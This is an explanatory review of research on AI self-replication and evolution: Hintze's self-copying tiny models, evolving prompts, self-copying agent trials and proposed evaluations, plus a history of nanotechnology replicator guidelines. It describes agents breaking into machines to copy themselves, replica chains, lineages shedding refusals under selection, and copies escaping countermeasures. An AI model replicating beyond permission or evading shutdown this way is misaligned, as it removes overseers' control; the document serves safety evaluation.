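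Sayama and Nehaniv's criterion is looser, requiring only the capacity for inheritable mutation. They accept von Neumann's machine although nothing in its grid produces variation. Copying a weights file produces no variation either, but if someone fine-tuned the parent (trained it a little further on new examples), the same commands would copy the new file just as accurately.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The looser one is better for classification, and by that standard an agent that copies its own weights is capable of self-reproduction. Hintze asks whether a population of such agents would evolve, which depends on how often changes occur. Copying errors would supply almost none, so the variation would have to come from somewhere else. If one bit in 10^15 were miscopied without being detected, only about one in 2,300 copies of a 54-gigabyte file (4.3 × 10^11 bits) would contain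 an error, and one wrong bit among 27 billion weights would usually make no noticeable difference.

### A genome that trains its own offspring

In Hintze's first experiments, a small model passes on a string of text, called its genome, rather than its weights. The model outputs the genome in response to the phrase "Let there be life!". The surrounding software, "the box", then runs the genome as a program, which builds a new, untrained model and trains it on the genome until it can output the genome too. Like von Neumann's tape, the genome is used both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy.

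Mutations arise because a language model samples each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so even a model that has memorised a string will sometimes produce a wrong character.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze sampled 20 offspring from each of three generations and found 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, or about one wrong byte in 5,400 if errors are independent. None of the mutants could reproduce, because nearly the whole genome was working code. In one mutant, the filename for saving the new model had changed from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", which the box doesn't look for.

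To find out whether offspring inherit mutations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had "evs." in place of the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its own offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

### Selection for better copying

That genome had little room to improve because it already copied itself well, so Hintze built a worse one that produced exact copies in only 5.5% of its offspring. Its size and training settings depended on 48 lines of comments that mutations could alter without breaking the program.

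A population of 100 then competed for computing power. Each organism could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training its own model used part of this, and each offspring required one trillion of what was left. The founder needed 15.6 trillion for training, so it could make 24 offspring. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, with no other measure of fitness.

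The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. By generation 16, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations explain the rise. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two of the comment lines. The first made the network slightly wider and the second made it learn faster. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce at the end carried both.

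A population's survival can depend heavily on how parents are selected. In an earlier run, the software chose parents only by how fast they copied themselves. The fastest was a mutant that barely trained its model, and it filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population was extinct a generation later.

### What a lineage keeps and what it loses

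Hintze next gave single lineages extra content to carry. At each step, a program compared several offspring and continued with the best one, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

One lineage carried a controller, a row of 64 letters that steers an agent in a simple game. The agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and its sensors have a blind spot between them, so it must remember what it saw a moment earlier. The first controller got 47.5% of trials right. The best possible controller without memory gets 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and had a perfect controller at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

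It adapted this quickly because the variation was confined to the controller. The genome trained each model to make uncertain predictions for the controller's 64 letters, so offspring differed from their parent in about four of them. On average, 16 of 20 offspring matched the parent everywhere else.

Content that wasn't under selection decayed. A second lineage, selected for copying accurately with few resources, carried a short story in its comments. The resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. In a third lineage, which carried 100 facts, 26 of the lines had changed after 300 steps and the model could answer 84 of the questions. Even the controller lineage deteriorated where selection didn't act. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed per copy, and one at step 97 damaged the code that produced the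 variation, so that it could no longer write three of the twelve letters.

### Populations that switched mutation off

In the experiment closest to real self-copying agents, the genome is the model's weights. The model outputs a program that copies its weights file and changes each weight with a small probability. The offspring inherits the altered weights and then writes its own program. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, measuring fitness by success in the block-catching game.

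At the highest mutation rate, one in 10,000, about one of the network's 10,761 weights changed per offspring. Most populations at that rate died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. At every rate, the organisms that could still reproduce got only a little better at the game, succeeding in 57–60% of trials on average, up from 50%. About 70% of the text the model had to write was code for copying, so most mutations with any effect damaged the copying.

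In twelve of the populations, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent for 20 generations. The cause was the same in all twelve. In nearly every organism that could reproduce, the model had begun to write a # in the line of code that alters the weights, and Python ignores whatever follows that character.

Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a variant that doesn't mutate has more working offspring. Suppose 10% of a normal organism's offspring carry lethal mutations. A non-mutating variant then has about 1.11 times as many working offspring (1/0.9), and its numbers relative to the others grow by that factor each generation. It goes from 1% of the population to half in about 44 generations. A helpful mutation could give the others a bigger advantage, but only if it appears before they die out.

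Selection also lowers mutation rates in organisms, but it never brings them to zero. More accurate copying takes more of an organism's resources, and at some point further improvements are too small for selection to favour. A computer, however, can copy a file perfectly using almost no resources. Once a lineage has stopped mutating, it can't regain the ability through mutation, so its evolution ends unless something outside the lineage changes it.

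Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations run under that rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, about 97% of offspring are identical to the parent, so the rule left hardly any able to reproduce.

How far this applies to large models is uncertain, because these networks were tiny and the mutations fell at random across the whole network. A large model may tolerate small random changes much better, just as it can tolerate having its weights rounded for compression. Hintze also leaves open whether someone could design a replicator that avoids the problem.

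Exact copying ends evolution only when every line of descent does it, and some exact copying can even help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line gets. A successor can differ greatly from its parent, so a good design may lead only to bad ones, and average fitness can fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of exact copies, the population converges on the fittest design it can reach, because exact copies preserve good designs while other lines keep producing new ones.

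### Teaching a larger model, and the risk from tiny ones

The genome of a real language model can't contain everything the model has learned, so Hintze tried having a parent model teach its child. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model with 0.6 billion weights. The child started with random weights and learned to match its parent's predictions on text the parent had produced.

After training on 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre processor, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. On a four-choice test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 70%, that would mean a score of 40%. The child learned the genome much sooner, and most of the genomes it produced worked from about 1 billion tokens on.

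More training would help, but it isn't clear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the margin, although a straight line fits the results as well. Hintze measured only one generation and expects each further one to lose more. If every child kept a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original's. Training a population of 100 children more thoroughly, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

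Based on these results, Hintze considers tiny replicators a nearer evolutionary risk than large models. Tiny replicators can already evolve into narrow machines using few resources, and one selected to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks is "within reach". Large models are not evolving this way, because teaching takes many resources and loses knowledge, while copying weights tends to end in exact copies. No single model can yet combine the two. Five of nine flagship models wrote a genome that replicated for two generations, but the smallest model to do so had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

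The warning about tiny replicators needs qualifying because the box ran their code, provided the computing power and drew the samples. Outside the laboratory, something else would have to do all this. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some computer viruses already change their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software. A tiny language model would add much to the danger only if it did this better than existing methods.

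### Copying the weights and training the copy

Hintze describes another route but did not test it. An agent could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts. The copy would also inherit the texts and could alter them before making its own copy. This would require one fine-tuning run per generation and keep most of the parent's knowledge. It would also confine variation to the texts, much as the successful controller lineage confined it to 64 letters. Some existing systems do part of this by writing their own fine-tuning data, and others by merging and mutating the weights of several models. Hintze knew of none that inherits, varies and selects a collection of texts.

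Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. That distinction matters less than it may seem, because von Neumann's criterion is whether offspring inherit a change, regardless of how it arose. If fine-tuned copies differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants, selection acts on them whether the changes were accidental or deliberate.

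The distinction does affect speed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare evolution by selection alone with evolution in which offspring also inherit what their parents learned. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. When a fraction f choose it instead, the lineage falls behind the ideal one in each generation by an average of

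p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

measured in the logarithm of its size. Suppose conditions change so that p is 0.9, while almost every lineage still has f = 0.5. The loss is 0.37, so these lineages typically grow only 69% as much per generation as one with f = 0.9. If the better lineage starts as one individual in a million, it needs about 38 generations to make up half the population. If it starts as one in a trillion, it needs 75.

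Now suppose each generation learns to close half the remaining gap and passes on the result. Then f rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.875 over four generations, which brings the loss below 0.01 even if no individual had the right behaviour at the start. Lo and Zhao find that adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

Lo and Zhao show that when an agent measures success wrongly, extra search brings its lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection by actual results can eventually correct the error, but this may be slow.

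### Prompts, notes and memory

An agent can have offspring that differ from it without changing its weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small files of extra weights) among the things an AI system could pass on. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

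Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether prompts alone can evolve. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In every round the agents answered the same arithmetic problem and received 100 units of currency for it. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged one unit per token of output. The software replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one that had a reworded version of a successful agent's prompt. In a neutral condition, it removed agents and chose parents at random.

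| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so they could not have been adapting on purpose. In the first market, an agent with average starting accuracy lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. Surviving prompts there included instructions to double-check calculations. In the other market, surviving prompts included the instruction to be "a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed there even though the rules did not reward wrong answers, because reasoning takes tokens and selection against tokens removed it too. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from one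 founder.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. Some of the gain in the first market may therefore be due to rewording rather than selection. The collapse in the second market went against this tendency, so it is the stronger evidence of selection.

This shows heritable variation without self-replication, because the experimenters' software did all the choosing and copying. In the Fudan trials, the agents did the copying themselves, usually by transferring their whole folder with one command, so any notes saved there would have gone with it. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, such notes made a small model's successors much better at working with unfamiliar hardware. An agent that keeps notes and copies them along with its weights already has heritable variation, even if its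 weights never change.

The dispute about exact copies is therefore only about the weights file. Changes in text have limited effect because a prompt mostly draws on abilities that the weights already provide. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, already had the ability to do the arithmetic before its prompt told it to work step by step. Notes can add information, such as which commands work on a particular device, but they are unlikely to turn a weak model into a strong one.

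### Exact copies, varying copies and danger

An exact copy of a dangerous AI is dangerous as soon as it starts running. It has the same abilities and aims as its parent, including any that the developers failed to notice, and doesn't need generations of selection to acquire them. Exact copying also helps defenders, because what they learn from one copy applies to the others.

That advantage may not last if the copies vary. Suppose a countermeasure removes 999 of 1,000 copies, and the last one escapes because of a difference its offspring inherit. If its descendants double in number every three days, there will be 1,000 copies again within a month, all resistant. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that any imperfect control on reproduction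 selects most strongly for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

However, exact copies of a capable model behave less uniformly than exact copies of a bacterium. The same weights give different answers from one run to the next, and an agent that fails with one method can try another. A lack of heritable variation therefore protects people less against a capable agent than it would against an ordinary computer worm.

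Boudry, a philosopher, thinks that Müller and his colleagues overstate how close uncontrolled evolution is. People still decide which AI systems to keep and copy, and they mostly choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile animals. A drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous and hard to eradicate, and expects such systems to appear at some point. They would probably lead to an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

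Thousands of generations may take less time than one would expect. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade Research's trials, so 1,000 in a row would take three to six weeks, though a real chain would probably run out of suitable computers first. Some harmful changes would also need far fewer generations. At the third hop of those trials, Qwen3.5-122B refused to continue in 78% of runs. A prompt variant that halved the refusals would lead to nearly three times as many attempts, so selection would quickly favour it. A lineage could lose its safety training this way without developing any drive for dominance.

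Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, concede that the self-copying seen so far is not a result of evolution, but argue that it "allows for a transition" to evolution that nobody controls. They want regulation before the danger is obvious because the possible harm is so great. Their argument needs heritable variation as well as copying. Exact copies of weights don't supply that variation, but notes and prompts can. The experiments have not shown a population of replicas surviving outside human control long enough for selection to change it.

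If such a population did survive, its aims would be hard to predict. Hintze's lineages lost whatever selection did not preserve, and any aim, harmful or harmless, could fade in the same way if it did not help with copying. Lineages that varied only in their text would be more stable, because they would keep the parent's weights and therefore most of its abilities and tendencies. Their instructions would still adapt to whatever people did to stop them.

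## Which AI self-copying behaviours warrant evaluation

Evaluators want to catch dangerous copying before it starts a lineage of AI systems that can adapt to countermeasures. They can't test every way a system might multiply. One option is to test only behaviours that count as genuine self-replication. The table shows which of seven behaviours would qualify under each of the five positions. No theorist or evaluator has ruled on all seven, so the verdicts are interpretations of the criteria, and some are open to dispute.

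| Behaviour | Universal construction | Self-directed copying | Heritable variation | Intervention | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scaling by a cloud service | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent copying files it was given | Yes | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Split |
| Chain replication onto new machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| A strong model installing a weaker one | No | No | No | No | No |
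| A self-propagating prompt | No | Undecided | Yes | No | No |
| A model that trains its offspring from a genome | No | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Copying with fine-tuning | Yes | Undecided | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |

"Universal construction" means the repaired version of that criterion, in which a system has a general ability to build things and uses it to make the copy. "Heritable variation" requires only that a change to the parent's description would reappear in working offspring. A "yes" under "Intervention" means that the copying stops without the system's working part and that the result is a copy of the whole system. The system's contribution may still be small, because Doubrovinski measures it without setting a minimum.

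### The less obvious verdicts

An agent copying a folder passes the strictest of the theorists' criteria because an agent that can transfer any folder and start any program can install whatever it has the files for. This ability is easier to achieve in software than in von Neumann's grid, where a universal constructor takes tens of thousands of cells. Claude showed this ability when it installed Qwen. The self-propagating prompt and Hintze's small models lack it because each can produce only one kind of text.

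Cloud scaling meets the criterion for heritable variation because the scaling software starts each new instance from a stored package. Later instances inherit any change an engineer makes to the package, but not changes a running instance makes to its own memory. The package therefore behaves like a genome and the instance like a body, although the model does none of the copying.

An agent that copies its own files divides into the two parts that Doubrovinski requires, a description (the files on disk) and a machine (the running process). Copies inherit changes to the files but not changes held only in the process's memory, because the new process loads from the files. The copying ends if someone stops the process, even if the files remain.

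A self-propagating prompt has no division between description and machine. Applications copy all of its text, and the machine that carries it out belongs to the host. In Hintze's experiments, the parent doesn't store the genome separately. The genome exists only as output that the model's weights produce when prompted, so it is unclear which weights count as description and which as machine.

A strong model that installs a weaker one, such as Claude installing Qwen, meets none of the criteria. Doubrovinski discusses a similar case, in which von Neumann's copier duplicates the description of some other machine. The copier doesn't reproduce, because nobody could recover it from what it made, just as nobody could recover Claude from a working copy of Qwen. Langton's criterion also requires the same information to serve as both instructions and data, but here Claude's weights supply the instructions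 and Qwen's weights are the data.

Copying with fine-tuning gets several "undecided" verdicts because the criteria don't specify how much a copy may differ from its parent. Doubrovinski requires that a short program can recover the parent from the offspring, which extensive training might prevent. Liu and colleagues require the agent to replicate its own weights, which training changes. An evaluator would presumably accept a copy after ten minutes of fine-tuning and reject one after a year, but no definition sets a limit.

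Langton's test also gives no clear result for an agent that copies files it was given, because the agent's share of the work depends on what the experimenters supplied. The Fudan and Shanghai groups count this case as self-replication, whereas Palisade Research and METR require the system to get its own computers.

### Why none of the criteria can choose the tests

Some trivial copying is dangerous, such as using a single command to start 1,000 copies on an unmonitored cloud account, while some non-trivial copying is harmless, at least where it happens now. For example, Hintze's small models pass Langton's test and inherit mutations, but according to Hintze they run in a sandbox with no network access and can write only to their own directories.

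Each criterion would therefore make a poor filter on its own. Heritable variation would flag every routine deployment. Self-propagating prompts, which can already spread between applications, would be missed under universal construction. Testing everything that at least one of the five positions accepts would still miss a strong model installing a weaker one. That case matters because a criminal who wants 1,000 hijacked computers running a capable public model doesn't care whether the same model carried out the attack. If the installed model is capable enough to continue the attack, each installation can lead to another.

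It is better to choose tests by asking whether the copies could keep running when the people responsible try to stop them, and whether this depends on what the model can do. If it doesn't depend on the model, testing the model is pointless, though other precautions may be needed. On that basis, the order of priority would be:

1. Chain replication onto new machines. The copies can outlast the original, and the length of the chain depends on the model's skill, so the result bears directly on whether to release it.
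2. A strong model installing a weaker one. Researchers can use the same equipment and follow the installed models until the chain ends.
3. Copying with fine-tuning. Nobody has tested it, but a model that can already continue a chain would need only one further ability, so this test should follow soon after a model passes the first.
4. An agent copying files it was given. This is a cheap screening test, because a model that fails it is unlikely to manage anything harder. Success says little now that a model with 14 billion weights has done it.
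5. Self-propagating prompts. Whether one spreads depends largely on how an application stores and forwards text, so the application needs testing at least as much as the model.
6. A model that trains its offspring from a genome. Laboratories that run such experiments need containment rules more than developers need a release test. It would still be worth repeating one of Hintze's trials from time to time. None of the 18 models of up to 30 billion weights that Hintze ran locally wrote a working genome, and it would be useful to know when one can.
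7. Automatic scaling. A capability test would reveal nothing, since the scaling software responds to load. If an agent has permission to change its own scaling limits, however, the model decides how many copies run, and someone should review that permission.

This ranking concerns capability, not propensity.

### Four checks to add

Existing tests mostly record whether a copy ran. Four additions would show more about how it came to run and what could follow.

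The stand-in test replaces the agent's model with the best fixed script that engineers can write. The script should get everything in the agent's prompt, including addresses and passwords. Otherwise an agent could outperform the script just by having a password, much like the machine in Doubrovinski's example that works only because it matches a key. The script must also install the original model.

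For the result to count, the agent must clearly outperform the script. For example, the agent might succeed in 14 of 20 trials and the script in 6 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 40. Neither the Fudan and Shanghai groups nor Palisade Research made this comparison.

An evaluation of self-copying should vary the surroundings so that no script written in advance can handle them all. Multiplying the combinations isn't enough, because a script can deal with each option separately. Suppose a target can have any of four weaknesses, four restrictions on file transfer, five operating systems and five folder arrangements. That makes 400 different targets, but a script needs only 18 branches, one for each option, to cope with all of them. The experimenters therefore have to keep some options hidden from whoever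 writes the script.

An agent's result counts only if its success rate holds up on the unfamiliar options while the script's falls sharply. If the agent's rate also falls sharply, its earlier success probably depended on recognising a familiar problem.

Some evaluations already do part of this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research used four kinds of weakness, varied the start-up scripts and transfer methods, and wrote three versions of the copying instructions that revealed different amounts about what to copy. The Fudan group tried three added obstacles, and the AI Security Institute wrote easier and harder variants of its RepliBench tasks. But none of them compared the agent with a script on options that the script's writers hadn't seen. Palisade has also published its prompts and set-ups, so later models may have learned from them, and future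 tests will need new ones.

**The evaluation should require the replica to make a working replica.** The experimenters switch off the parent, because the replica might otherwise depend on it without anyone noticing. They then give the replica a new target and leave it to start its own successor. The replica passes only if that successor works. Hintze gives the evolutionary reason for this standard, which is that offspring that can't reproduce contribute nothing to later generations. If a strong model installs a weaker one, the same test shows where the chain of replication stops.

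Existing evaluations cover this check best. RepliBench's Recursive Replication task tests whether an agent's copy can do the same copying task, according to the AI Security Institute. Palisade Research went further by including the break-in and, in its four-computer chain, leaving every launch to the agents. A stricter test would also switch off each parent.

If 32 runs produce no grandchild, the true success rate could still be as high as 9% (at the 95% confidence level). Even a rate of one in 240 could keep a chain of replicas going if each stayed undetected for ten days, and ruling out that rate would take about 720 failures in a row. Few evaluators will run that many trials, so evaluators should also record the stage at which each run failed. A model that never gets past the break-in is further from success than one that runs out of time while transferring the weights.

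One test is to alter something in the parent and look for the alteration in its grandchildren. The alteration should be harmless and not affect the copying. For example, experimenters could put a made-up word in the parent's notes and fine-tune the parent slightly so that it answers a nonsense question with a different made-up word. They would then look for both words in the grandchildren.

If the grandchild has the word from the parent's notes, the lineage can pass on changes in its text, and selection could act on them. If the grandchild gives the answer trained into the parent's weights, its weights came from the parent's own file. If it works but doesn't give that answer, some agent along the way probably downloaded the public version of the model. An ordinary success rate can't distinguish a download from a copy of the parent's weights. Testing only the first generation isn't enough,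 because the parent may have written the word into its copy as part of the task. Finding the word in the second generation shows that the copy passed it on.

Hintze ran a similar check on tiny models by following a misspelling through two further generations. The main evaluations of AI agents do not include one. This check is the least urgent of the four, but it would give early warning that replicas had begun to vary.

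### The Foresight guidelines

People have tried before to turn ideas about self-replication into safety rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, some engineers expected nanotechnology to produce machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including more machines, and feared that they would escape. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

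The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, helped organise a workshop on the problem in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The June 2000 version of the resulting guidelines includes this rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Under the guidelines, evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system "is discouraged", and replicated information should be free of errors.

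The guidelines prohibited replication outside human control, whether or not the replicator could evolve, and treated evolution as a further danger. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft them, explain that a replicator can't evolve out of human control or develop "an independent agenda" if it can't survive mutation.

The design rules show how engineers might achieve this. A device that carries its own description should encrypt it, so that any copying error turns the whole description into nonsense. Nearly every change would then be fatal, which would remove heritable variation but still allow exact copying. Other rules would make devices depend on an artificial "vitamin" that nature doesn't supply, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Devices could also have expiry dates, and replicating systems should leave a record that inspectors can follow.

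Some of these ideas apply to AI. An agent that sends its requests to a company's model resembles a device that depends on broadcasts, because the company can stop every copy by refusing to answer. An agent that runs its own copy of publicly available weights doesn't depend on a company in this way. Expiring logins would serve much the same purpose as the rule on expiry dates, and records of each new instance would do the same for the rule on tracing. The rule about errors helps less, since computers already copy weights almost perfectly and exact copies can be dangerous too.

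The Foresight Institute's guidelines favoured voluntary rules partly because biologists had regulated their own work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review although they didn't have to. The institute also argued that a ban obeyed by 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the other 0.01%, and that harsh rules would push research into secrecy. That argument supports defences against rule-breakers at least as much as it supports lenient rules.

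The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but said that people could relax them later, as biologists had done. The nanotechnology company Zyvex endorsed them in 2000 and wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow them. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

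Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get round most of the guidelines' rules, and that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines hard for industry to accept. By then the guidelines had become a set of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5.

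The 2006 version also defines an "autonomous replicator" as a device that contains both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so, much like von Neumann's machine with its tape. This definition shows the danger of borrowing a theorist's criterion, because it would exclude a biological virus, which has the instructions but uses a cell's machinery, and an AI agent, which doesn't build computers. The 2000 rule is safer in this respect because it prohibits an outcome, replication in an uncontrolled environment, however much of the work the replicator does.

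By 2006 the guidelines' supporters had also concluded that nobody needed autonomous replicators, because nanoscale factories could make products, including parts for more factories, without any machine that could copy itself unaided. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* turned attention to how people would use the technology and who would control it. AI developers can make a similar separation, because they need many copies of a model to serve customers, but the model doesn't need the ability or permission to make them. Permission is easier to withhold than ability, since an agent that is good at ordinary system administration already has many of the skills for copying itself.

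Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, recommended that once self-replicating nanotechnology was imminent, people consider holding a conference like the one at Asilomar in 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. Self-copying AI is already past that point, so evaluators can test existing systems, whereas the people who met in Monterey had to write rules for nanotechnology that nobody could build or test. A developer that says its model can't replicate outside human control can let someone else test that claim by trying to make the model do so.
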